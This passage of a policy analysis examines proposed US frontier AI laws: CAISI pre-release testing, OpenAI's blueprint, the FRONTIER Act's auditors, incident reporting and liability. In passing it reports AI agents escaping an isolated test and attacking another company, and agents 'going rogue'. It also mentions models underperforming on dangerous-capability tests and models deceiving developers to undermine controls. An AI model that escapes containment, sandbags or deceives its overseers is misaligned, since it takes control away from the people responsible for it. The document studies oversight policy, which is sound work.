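Under the bill, developers could still refuse testing, and those most likely to refuse may also be the ones whose models most need it. This would leave the public no worse off than it is today. But the bill's limits on using companies' information could do harm, because they would also apply to governments that have the power to regulate.

The bill would leave state AI laws in place, including the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois. Suppose a developer loses control of a model during an internal test and tells CAISI, and a state law also requires the developer to report the incident to the state. The sensible reading is that the state could act on the report it receives, because it obtained that information itself. The draft of June 16 and the 2024 House bill both supported this reading by leaving existing reporting duties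 unchanged. Without that clause, the company could argue in court that the state may not regulate it based on facts it has also given to CAISI. The company might lose, but the argument could delay enforcement and would give companies a reason to tell CAISI about a problem first.

Federal agencies would face a similar difficulty. Commerce had evidence about Fable 5 that did not depend on what Anthropic had told CAISI, because the model was public and the warning came from Amazon. There may be no such evidence for an unreleased model. If a voluntary test showed that an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company might argue that no agency could use the result to restrict the model.

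Much would depend on whether a test result counts as information that the company "provided". CAISI's staff produce the result, but they can do so only because the company has given them the model. If courts ruled that results were covered, the government might know about a serious danger and be unable to use its best evidence. If courts ruled that they weren't, companies would have much less protection than the bill seems to promise, and less reason to volunteer.

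Congress could fix part of this fairly easily by restoring the deleted clause and stating that governments may use facts they obtain independently, even if CAISI has the same facts. It could also make an exception for imminent threats to life. Companies might then share somewhat less, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff, since the government would be testing for biological weapons and cyberattacks so that it could act against them.

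## What would compulsory testing without a power to block releases achieve?

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation, goes further than the House bill. It would make CAISI the government's "primary institution for frontier AI safety" and require developers to submit their most capable models for testing before release. But CAISI could not block a release, however bad the test results. OpenAI published the blueprint on June 2, ten days before Lutnick's letter took Fable 5 offline.

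### OpenAI's three phases

OpenAI wants Congress to add to CAISI's duties gradually, as the center gains staff and equipment.

1. Foundation. Congress makes CAISI permanent and funds it. The director reports directly to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet-level official. CAISI gets hiring rules like those of CHIPS for America, the Commerce Department's semiconductor program, so that it can recruit quickly and offer competitive pay. National security agencies lend it staff and data, and it gains access to classified computers.
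2. Compulsory evaluation. Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, developers must submit their most capable models before public release. CAISI measures what a model can do, tests its safeguards and judges the risk that remains. The law also defines how much a later version must change before it needs a new test.
3. Outside assessors. CAISI writes standards for technical assessments and certifies private organizations to carry them out. Developers above a certain level of capability undergo these assessments periodically, even when they have nothing to release.

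The third phase is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors. A test before release could miss progress toward this inside a company. Under OpenAI's plan, developers would send measurements of that progress to CAISI, and the certified assessors would check the measurements using CAISI's methods.

Those methods don't exist yet. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank, points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. Khan's clause-by-clause markup of the blueprint, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), recommends starting to build the assessment system early, since it will take years. Khan also questions the need for private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers and the government could assess them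 itself, perhaps sooner and more independently.

OpenAI also did not specify when the second phase would start, how to judge whether CAISI is ready, or which official would decide. Congress could pass the first phase and never reach the second, which would leave CAISI with little more than the House bill offers. A statute could avoid this by starting compulsory testing on a set date unless Congress postpones it.

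The rest of the blueprint would require developers to publish their safety procedures, report serious incidents and hire an outside auditor every year. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks.

### The two clauses that limit CAISI

The first limit is that CAISI would recommend changes to a model after testing it, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments", in OpenAI's words. The developer would decide whether to deploy the model, and would have to disclose publicly what CAISI found and how the company responded.

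The second limit is a deadline, which Congress would set by law. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty". OpenAI did not propose a length for the review.

Khan writes that these two clauses bring "mandatory" closer to "advisory", and that CAISI would work in practice like "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

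### One model, reviewed twice

Suppose Congress has enacted OpenAI's plan with a 30-day deadline, the period in Trump's June order. A developer gives CAISI a new model on March 1 and plans to release it on March 31.

By March 20, CAISI's evaluators have found a jailbreak that gets the model to give accurate help with making a virus more dangerous. They recommend that the developer train a classifier to block the jailbreak and, until it works, restrict detailed biology answers to vetted researchers. The developer could do both and launch late, or it could reject both and release the model unchanged on March 31, as long as it published the finding and its response.

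Another part of the blueprint might make ignoring CAISI's advice riskier for the developer. OpenAI wants companies to "implement appropriate safeguards" and to face enforceable consequences if they fail to meet their safety obligations. A regulator could argue that ignoring the advice breaks that duty. But OpenAI did not say who would decide which safeguards are appropriate, and any penalty would come after the release.

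OpenAI also didn't say whether the company must publish before the launch or may wait until afterwards. Hospitals, customers and other officials can prepare only if they know in advance. The company can't publish everything, since a full description of the jailbreak would help people use it. OpenAI would let companies redact their general transparency reports to protect security and trade secrets, categories that Khan considers broad enough to cover almost anything. If the same rule applied to test results, the developer could reduce a serious warning to a vague sentence. Congress could prevent this by letting CAISI publish its own summary.

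Now suppose two other companies submit models in the same week. CAISI has only a few biologists, and they have not finished testing by March 31. The developer may release the model that day, with the same flaw. On April 14 CAISI finds the jailbreak. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the company can still add a classifier, though users have had two weeks to find the jailbreak. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies.

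The blueprint doesn't make clear whether the developer would have to publish and answer a finding that arrived late. Congress should require it, because otherwise a missed deadline would end the developer's duty to disclose as well as its duty to wait. The law should also start the 30-day period only when CAISI has working access to the model, so that a developer couldn't use up the time by answering questions slowly.

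OpenAI's plan would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that "have not undergone a recognized safety evaluation". A sensible rule would depend on the result of the evaluation, but this one, as worded, requires only that an evaluation took place. An agency could therefore use the model that got the bad result on March 20, but not the model whose review was late, unless another recognized evaluator had tested it.

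### The case for testing without a veto

Compulsory testing would give the government information it can't count on today. Five companies let CAISI test their models by agreement, but any of them could stop, and a new developer might never agree to testing. Under OpenAI's plan, a company would break the law by refusing. Even if the developer ignored the finding of March 20, officials would have 11 days to warn other agencies and prepare.

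The public would also learn more if developers had a legal duty to publish CAISI's findings about American models, which the administration has withheld since June 2026. Officials could still classify the results, and this would be more likely if CAISI were given classified data and computers, as OpenAI wants.

Developers sometimes withhold a model over safety concerns without being ordered to. In September, OpenAI scrapped the release of a new Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April. But a less cautious company, or one that badly needed the revenue, might have decided differently.

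The main reason to withhold a veto is that officials could misuse it. The White House removed Collin Burns partly because of his past work at Anthropic. An administration with a veto might hold up a disfavored company's model and cite safety as the reason. Khan criticizes the blueprint but accepts that keeping "a single government censor" out of the release decision is a legitimate aim.

The tests are also imprecise, as CAISI's two different hacking scores for GLM-5.2 showed. A mistaken finding that a developer can dispute in public does less harm than a mistaken veto, which could delay a release by months. Developers also have less reason to train their models to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities if the results can't block a release.

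OpenAI's plan may also be easier to pass than a stricter one. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants much tougher rules than the states have adopted, but finds it hard to object to a time-limited test that does not by itself block a release. He thinks such a test would help the leading companies. He also quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who prefers mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency because it is less likely to become a licensing system.

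But Mowshowitz expects that if a test result came back "flashing red", national security officials would act whether or not Congress had authorized them to, and the major companies would go along. Something similar happened with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI held back at the White House's request.

If he is right, OpenAI's plan would not protect companies from a government veto. Officials could still block releases informally, with no written standard and no clear way to appeal, and an adverse finding from CAISI would give them a better excuse to do so. This seriously weakens the argument about misuse. Congress would also have to limit those informal methods and decide who may order a stop in an emergency.

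### Who decides what counts as dangerous?

OpenAI, which would be subject to this law, proposed the limits on the regulator. In a September 16 letter, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked Senate leaders to have "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. The coalition argued that technology companies have shown they can't set their own safety rules (ARI, 2026).

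A company's interest in the outcome is a good reason to check its proposal carefully, but doesn't show that the proposal is wrong. Anthropic also makes money by releasing models, but eight days after OpenAI's blueprint it proposed letting the government block or reverse releases that fail a test.

Khan is more worried about the tests than about the wording of the law. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with frontier developers on how to measure recursive self-improvement, and to use figures the developers supply. Whoever designs the measure largely decides what counts as dangerous. For example, if the agreed measure counted only research projects that AI completed with no human help, a company where AI did nine-tenths of the work and a person approved each project at the end would score zero.

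CAISI has to ask the companies for help because most of the experts work for them. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having independent researchers validate them and giving CAISI the final say. Congress could add these safeguards at little cost and without changing the rest of OpenAI's plan.

### The deadline

Under the deadline rule, companies that want less scrutiny would benefit from a weak CAISI. Scrutiny could fall without a repeal of the testing requirement if Congress left CAISI's appropriation unchanged while the number of models grew. Khan calls the rule "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission", objecting that it would bind companies least when CAISI was most overloaded.

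OpenAI's phases partly address this objection, because compulsory testing would begin only when CAISI could handle it. But a later Congress could cut the budget, and companies sometimes release models close together, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in June 2026.

Still, some deadline is necessary. Without one, CAISI could block a model by never finishing the review, despite the rule against vetoes. Companies also need a deadline so they can plan. The summer's tests began before the government had finished its testing framework, and in July Lehane wrote that their main lesson was the need for a "consistent and repeatable approach".

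Khan suggests a better default, a time-limited extension. Congress could let CAISI extend testing once, by 14 days, if CAISI told the developer in writing which tests remained. In the example above, CAISI would have found the jailbreak on the last day of the extension, before the public had the model. The developer could meanwhile give the model to a small group of trusted partners, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. If CAISI still hadn't finished after 14 days, the developer could release the model, so slow testing could not block a release indefinitely.

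The extension would not make up for a permanent shortage of staff. If CAISI could test only half the models it received, it would soon need an extension for nearly every one and would still miss many of the later deadlines.

### Would disclosure change what companies do?

Disclosure works best when the people who read it are also the people at risk. A bank that learns a model leaks customer data can buy a different one. Most victims of an engineered epidemic would not be the developer's customers, so a finding about biological weapons might barely reduce its sales. A finding that a model is unusually good at hacking could even attract buyers, since security firms want capable models.

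Courts could make a published warning harder to ignore. OpenAI wants companies to remain liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, and a company that had rejected CAISI's advice would have to explain why if it were sued. But OpenAI left the details open, and Khan notes that Congress would still have to define the standard of care, who could sue, and whether following the framework would protect a company from liability. Damages also come too late for the worst cases, because they can't undo a biological attack or bring back a model that has escaped control.

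Mowshowitz dismisses million-dollar fines and suspects that even billion-dollar ones would not be enough on their own. He also worries that the administration might enforce the law selectively, or not at all.

Disclosure would probably help most with flaws that a developer can easily fix before launch, such as a jailbreak that a new classifier blocks. Few companies would want to publish a warning and admit that they had ignored an easy fix. Disclosure would help least in the rare case where no fix works and the only safe choice is to give up the release, because the company would then lose the most by heeding the warning.

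### Did OpenAI change its position in September?

OpenAI made a more urgent appeal on September 9, after some of its own agents had gone rogue, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the company's requests. The word "gates" suggests that a model would have to pass the evaluations before release, which would be a big change from June.

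OpenAI's September appeal, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), did not change the company's position on a veto. It mentions only one gate, which is internal. OpenAI's staff had to evaluate Astra's alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend) before the company could use it more widely in its own work. The Next Web seems to have turned this description of OpenAI's own practice into a demand for legislation. On federal law, Lehane referred back to the June blueprint, which rules out blocking releases.

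The company's position did change in other ways. In June it wanted developers to report serious incidents involving "deployed models", which might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, since that happened during an evaluation. In September Lehane also asked for prompt written notice to the victims when a model breaks through another organization's security during development or testing. He also wanted the law to require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behavior. The Next Web objects that large companies already do everything on OpenAI's list, so a law would mostly burden smaller ones. But Lehane wanted the requirements to apply only to the few well-funded companies at the frontier. A legal duty would also stop those companies from dropping a safeguard when it became inconvenient.

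The new request closest to a veto is for governments to set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". A law that obliged companies to stop at such a bar could restrict them more than a veto over releases, because it would also cover models still in development. But Lehane did not propose an official to enforce the bar. He wrote that OpenAI itself would slow down or stop if a risk became unacceptable. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three days later the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace of development.

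Lehane also promised to support serious bills that were "not exactly what we would have designed", so OpenAI may back a bill without agreeing with every clause. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that he endorsed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, on September 15. It called this the company's first support for a federal mandate of that kind, although the June blueprint had already proposed yearly audits.

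The same bill provides for emergency orders. An auditor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case for a possible order, according to a summary from the Office of Representative Trahan (2026). Under OpenAI's own plan, by contrast, a CAISI finding leads only to a recommendation and a public disclosure. OpenAI's support for the bill's audits does not commit it to supporting the orders.

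Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. The senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

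## How would binding rules and licensed auditors work?

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft, and its successor, the FRONTIER Act, would give federal officials some power to make binding rules and have licensed private auditors check the largest developers. Neither would require companies to submit models for government testing before release, so both would require less on that point than OpenAI's blueprint would.

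The U.S. House of Representatives' June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would make CAISI the regulator. It lists 27 duties for the center, many of them close to its present work. The main new duty is to license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that would assess how well a developer manages catastrophic risk. CAISI's director would write the rules for IVOs, review their findings and revoke licenses. The commerce secretary, after consulting the director, would write the rules on what developers must publish and report.

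In July the draft's sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, introduced a revised bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It doesn't mention CAISI and puts a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of rulemaking and licensing. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill for creating this post in a single line among the definitions, even though the new official would have only 180 days to set up the rules and reporting systems.

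| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses IVOs | CAISI's director | The Under Secretary |
| Who must hire one | Developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| What the IVO checks | Compliance with the law and the quality of the company's safety procedures | Only the quality of the procedures (another auditor checks compliance) |
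| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Expiry | After three years | None |

The bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Charlie Bullock, who had called for a frontier-model law after the Fable 5 controls, described it as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but wanted some flaws fixed. Rep. Lori Trahan's office published his comment in *What They're Saying*, a collection of mostly favorable reactions.

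On November 19, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated version of the bill, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The details below come from the July text, which was then the only complete version.

### Three tiers of developer

The FRONTIER Act's duties increase with a developer's size, and each tier keeps the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
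|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time it launches; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; hire an outside auditor every year; summarize the risks of internal use every three months; register with the Under Secretary |
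| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

The dollar figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies, so a company and its affiliates could reach the $5 billion threshold by averaging about $1.7 billion a year combined.

A company must exceed both the spending and revenue figures to move up a tier. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion on AI in three years but had less than $50 million in revenue would therefore stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework, an auditor or an IVO, and without a public product it might never have to publish a report on a model. The bill's sponsors clearly care about risks inside companies, since they included internal use in the duties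 of the two higher tiers. Congress could cover such a laboratory by letting companies qualify for a higher tier through spending alone.

### The rules for safety frameworks

A frontier AI framework is a company's written procedures for managing catastrophic risk. Under the bill, a large developer's framework must explain how the company:

- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests its models against them;
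- decides whether to release a model or use it internally;
- has outsiders assess the risk and the safeguards;
- protects unpublished model weights from theft;
- responds to critical safety incidents;
- makes sure that its own staff follow the framework.

The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for each of these items and review them every year. The company would have to follow its framework as well as publish it. If it promised not to release a model that could help a novice make a nerve agent, and then released one, it would break federal law.

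The bill is less clear about how strict the rules could be. It refers to risk thresholds "utilized by such developer", which suggests that each company chooses its own. An ambitious Under Secretary might require every framework to include a threshold for biological weapons, and might also specify how low it must be. A company could reply that "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" concern what a framework covers, and leave the company to decide how much risk to accept.

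Enforcement is also a problem. The penalties apply to violations of section 4, which lists what a framework must contain, but the Under Secretary would issue the minimum requirements under section 3, and section 4 doesn't require developers to comply with them. A court might read the two sections together, but a company facing a large fine would argue against that reading. Adding a sentence to section 4 that requires compliance with the minimum requirements would fix this.

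The yearly audit would check whether a large developer has followed its framework. The auditor needs technical expertise but not a federal license. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

This audit would catch broken promises, but a company with a weak framework could pass it every year. For companies in the largest tier, the IVO would also judge whether the framework is good enough. No licensed assessor would do so for the middle tier, which could include a company that had spent $9 billion on AI.

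### Which incidents would companies report?

The bill defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model;
- deception by a model that undermines its developer's controls and materially raises catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

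*Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong essay, welcomes the fact that three of these require no actual harm. A developer would have to report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having enough information to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

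The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly have qualified as a "loss of control". The bill doesn't define the term, but it must cover agents that leave a supposedly isolated test and attack another company. The bill would have given OpenAI three days to tell the government, but would not have required it to tell Hugging Face. After the incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who supports the bill, wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). He was pushing for a committee vote in September.

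The July bill defines a critical safety incident more narrowly than the June draft, which also counted "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Amazon's discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards would probably have met the June definition. It probably would not meet the July one, because nobody had stolen the weights, lost control of the model or caused a catastrophe. The June wording was too broad, since researchers find small jailbreaks all the time and officials could not read a report on each. But a developer should have to report a jailbreak that unlocks a capability above one of its own danger thresholds. Under that rule, the government would have heard about a case like Fable 5 through a regular channel.

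Employees may know about problems that their company has not reported. The June draft would have protected those who spoke up, with remedies including reinstatement and double back pay. The July bill omits that section. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations. The bill lets members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially, and an employee could use that channel. But the channel would not cover, for example, a colleague's false statement to an auditor, and the bill offers no protection to an employee fired for reporting.

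### Licensing an IVO

To get a license, an organization would give the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, how it would recommend and check fixes, and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of safety.

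That is a lot to ask of an IVO, which cannot order a developer to do anything. The June draft made this worse by requiring CAISI to revoke an IVO's license if models the IVO had verified turned out to be unsafe. An honest IVO could have lost its license because a client ignored its warnings. The July bill adds an exception for cases where the IVO identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the failure was the developer's fault.

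The IVO would examine the company's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models in internal use. The developer would have to give it prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The June draft would have let companies impose "access limitations" to protect their secrets. The July bill drops that phrase but still allows narrowly tailored security and confidentiality rules. The IVO would have to describe any important limit on its access in its report, so the government would learn if a developer had kept it away from its newest model.

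These assessments follow a calendar, and no one has to finish assessing a model before the company releases it. A developer could launch a new model a month after one report, and the next report might not come for another five months. The bill partly makes up for this by requiring an IVO to file a supplemental report within seven days of determining that a new capability or change has invalidated an earlier favorable finding. The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time.

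The system would also start slowly. If the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by December 28. If the Under Secretary then licensed the first IVO on March 1, 2028, very large developers would have until March 1, 2029 to hire one. The first regular report might not arrive until that September, 26 months after the signing.

It could take much longer, because the bill sets no deadline for the first license. An Under Secretary who disliked the system could reject every applicant, and then developers' duty to hire an IVO would never begin. A fixed start date would prevent this, with the government doing the assessments itself if no private body had qualified by then.

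### When is a model safe enough?

IVOs would judge companies by a standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer would meet it if its safeguards were good enough that the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

The bill gives no formula, but the natural reading is a comparison of expected values. If *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe after safeguards and *H* the harm it would do, the safeguards are acceptable when

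*B* > *p* × *H*.

Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits but has a 1-in-400 chance of helping someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. If the assessor values each life at $10 million, the harm is $10 trillion and the expected harm is $25 billion, so the model fails because the expected harm exceeds the benefits. If a new classifier halves the probability to 1 in 800, the expected harm falls to $12.5 billion and the model passes.

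This test has some advantages over a rule that a model must pose no catastrophic risk, which no developer of a capable model could satisfy. A model that speeds up vaccine research may reduce the overall danger of epidemics, and an assessor should be able to count that benefit. The test also requires stronger safeguards as the possible harm grows.

But the result depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure well. If the assessor was wrong by a factor of two and the true chance with the classifier was still 1 in 400, the model should have failed. Estimates from two competent IVOs could easily differ by more than a factor of two.

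The test also doesn't require cheap improvements once a model has passed. Suppose a second safeguard would cost $5 million and cut the probability again, from 1 in 800 to 1 in 1,600. It would prevent $6.25 billion in expected harm, more than a thousand times its cost. Under the definition, the developer would not need to add it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. A better test would also require the developer to have adopted every safeguard that cost much less than the harm it was likely to prevent.

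The bill also does not specify whose benefits count or what to compare them with. A new model may be worth $20 billion to its users, but if a safer competitor could do nearly the same work, the extra benefit to society might be only $1 billion. The company and its customers get most of the benefit, while people who never use the model bear much of the risk.

The Under Secretary could deal with some of these problems by rule, since the bill calls for minimum requirements for assessments. These could include using a standard method to estimate probabilities and reporting a range instead of a single number. The Under Secretary could also require IVOs to measure benefits against the models already on the market.

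Only certain dangers count as catastrophic risk in this calculation. The harm must come from a single incident, so thousands of separate small frauds aided by a model would not count, however large the total. In June, the list of dangers covered help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The July bill added help with a "cyber weapon".

### An adverse report, step by step

Suppose an IVO assesses a very large developer, finds the 1-in-400 risk described above, and recommends the classifier. The developer thinks the risk is 1 in 1,000, which would make the expected harm $10 billion, and doesn't want to slow down its product.

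1. September 1. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company can't ask for a softer version before the government sees it.
2. September 15. The developer's 14 days are up. It tells the IVO in writing that it will not install the classifier, and explains why.
3. September 22. The IVO has had seven days to respond. It sends the developer a signed opinion that the company's response is inadequate.
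4. October 1. Thirty days after receiving the report, the developer files its own account with the Under Secretary, including the IVO's main findings and the signed opinion. By the same date it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The developer has met every deadline and owes no fine, even though the model is still on sale without the classifier. The bill's penalties for this process cover failures such as refusing access, missing a filing or misleading the government, but not refusing to follow the IVO's advice.

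The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check the findings or the company's progress. If the IVO concluded that a catastrophic risk was imminent, it would have to refer the case to the commerce secretary for a possible emergency order. The developer would remain responsible for addressing a serious risk that was not imminent.

Now suppose the developer does break the rules, by filing its account on November 10 instead of October 1. Each day counts as a separate violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, so 40 days could cost

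40 × $1 million = $40 million.

That is 0.8 percent of $5 billion, the revenue a company must exceed over 36 months to enter the top tier. A company at that level takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the fine would cost it roughly 22 percent of its revenue for the period the filing was late. A company with ten times the revenue would lose about 2 percent.

If the company also failed to reply to the IVO and to publish the report, and each failure lasted 40 days, the maximum penalty would rise to $120 million, or 2.4 percent of the threshold revenue. A court could impose less.

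Fines of this size should get companies to file their paperwork, since filing costs far less. They would be a weak deterrent if a company expected to lose a billion-dollar product launch by disclosing honestly. The attorney general's power to seek a court order may matter more, because a company that defies the order risks being held in contempt.

The penalties also appear to contain a drafting mistake. They cover the subsection that lets state attorneys general ask for reports, which gives developers nothing to violate, but omit the next subsection, which requires developers and IVOs to keep records for five years. As written, this part of the bill would not fine a company for destroying the evidence behind an assessment.

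### Should the recommendations bind?

The case for leaving recommendations optional is that an independent verification organization (IVO) can be wrong. In the example, the dispute is over an uncertain probability, and a private organization that isn't accountable to the public should not make the final decision about a product that millions of people use. Courts are also wary of laws that let private organizations give other companies binding orders.

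That is a good reason to involve a public official, but not to leave the decision with the developer. Congress could let the Under Secretary review a disputed IVO recommendation and, after hearing both sides, order the developer to correct the problem. The government would then be responsible for the decision while relying on the IVO's expertise.

The July bill may already offer a weaker way to enforce an IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary could try to require every developer's framework to include a promise to carry out those recommendations or submit disputes to the government. Developers must comply with their own frameworks, so breaking the promise would violate section 4. The licensing rules must also cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might be read to include action by developers, though in context it probably means action by the IVO. Companies would challenge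 either reading, so Congress should make its intention clear.

Even optional recommendations would have some effect. The Under Secretary would get the full report, the public would get a redacted one, and the IVO's signed opinion would make it hard for the company to pretend it had fixed the problem. If the company promised a fix and didn't make it, the IVO would have to report that within seven days of finding out. As with disclosure under OpenAI's plan, this should work best for cheap fixes.

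### Who chooses and pays the IVO?

The developer would "retain" its own IVO, so it would choose, and presumably pay, the organization that judges it. Issuers also chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

The market for IVOs would be especially vulnerable because it would have so few customers. Suppose five companies qualify as very large and three IVOs compete for their business. An IVO with two clients would lose half its income if one left after a harsh report. That risk could lead even an honest IVO to start giving clients the benefit of the doubt.

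For the simpler yearly audit, the bill bans financial ties between auditor and developer and pay that depends on the result, but it doesn't repeat either ban for IVOs. Instead, the Under Secretary must write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs and revoke the license of any that loses its independence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, supports the bill but asked the sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions.

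Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues that fixed rules can't keep up with AI but that competing verifiers can if they are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could produce better tests, but companies that choose their own verifier may prefer the most lenient one, which would lead verifiers to compete on leniency. Licensing can limit this only if the Under Secretary can tell a lenient assessment from a correct one before something goes wrong.

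Under the bill, the Under Secretary may have "a licensed IVO" write a report to reproduce or validate earlier findings. The clause doesn't require this to be the IVO the developer hired, so a different one could check the first one's work. If this happened regularly, auditors would take a greater risk by being lenient.

A stronger solution would be to assign qualified IVOs to developers at random and pay them from a common fund. The June draft would have let CAISI collect fees from large developers, which could have supplied the money. Random assignment would also stop an administration from sending a hostile assessor to a company it disliked. An IVO might be assigned a company whose systems it doesn't know well, but the bill already lets IVOs bring in specialist subcontractors.

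### Immunity from lawsuits

Financial auditors have another reason to be careful because investors can sue them. The bill would largely remove that incentive for IVOs. If a model assessed by a licensed IVO caused a catastrophe, nobody could sue the IVO over the resulting losses, except for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct.

Victims would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They could not demand documents from the IVO until it had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. An IVO that followed the bill and the Under Secretary's guidance would win automatically. The exception would not apply to a cyberattack that did $2 billion in damage but injured no one, even if the IVO had lied.

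The sponsors took the definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects the makers of emergency vaccines and drugs. The June draft also copied language requiring victims to describe the "covered countermeasure" they had received, a phrase that makes sense for a vaccine but not for an AI model. The July bill omits the phrase.

There are good reasons for some immunity. A catastrophe could cause more damage than a small testing organization could pay for, and insurers might refuse to cover it. Without protection, perhaps no one would apply for a license. Fear of lawsuits could also push IVOs to condemn every model, which would make their reports useless. The clause would give the model's developer no immunity, so victims could still try to sue it.

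But the bill goes further than this argument requires. Suppose an IVO skips its biology tests to save money and approves a model that later helps someone kill 60 people. The IVO would owe the families nothing unless they could show willful misconduct. It might lose its license, but the bill sets no fine for IVOs, even for knowingly false reports. This is hard to reconcile with Freedman's idea of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

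Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability at a sum that insurers would cover, and limit the immunity to organizations that used reasonable care. IVOs could survive an honest mistake, but careless ones would pay something for the harm they helped cause.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary would review the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending at least every two years, but could only raise them. This prevents the regulator from extending its reach to smaller companies. The restriction also makes sense if computing becomes so cheap that harmless models exceed 10^26 operations.

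A compute threshold could also miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. If better methods made developers four times as efficient, a model that needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations today would need only 3 × 10^25. It would be just as capable but would no longer count as a frontier model. Its developer would have no duties under the bill unless it had also trained a model above the threshold.

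The bill tells the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, taking improvements in efficiency into account. But the Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds, and improvements in efficiency would require lowering them. The June draft handled this better in one respect, because CAISI's director would have recommended new definitions to Congress every year, and these could have been broader or narrower.

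It would be safer to let the Under Secretary lower the thresholds than to rely on Congress to do so, because AI bills have moved slowly in 2026. The Under Secretary could lower them only for models with specific dangerous capabilities, after public comment and with a written explanation, so a startup with an ordinary chatbot would not be affected.

### How heavy is the burden?

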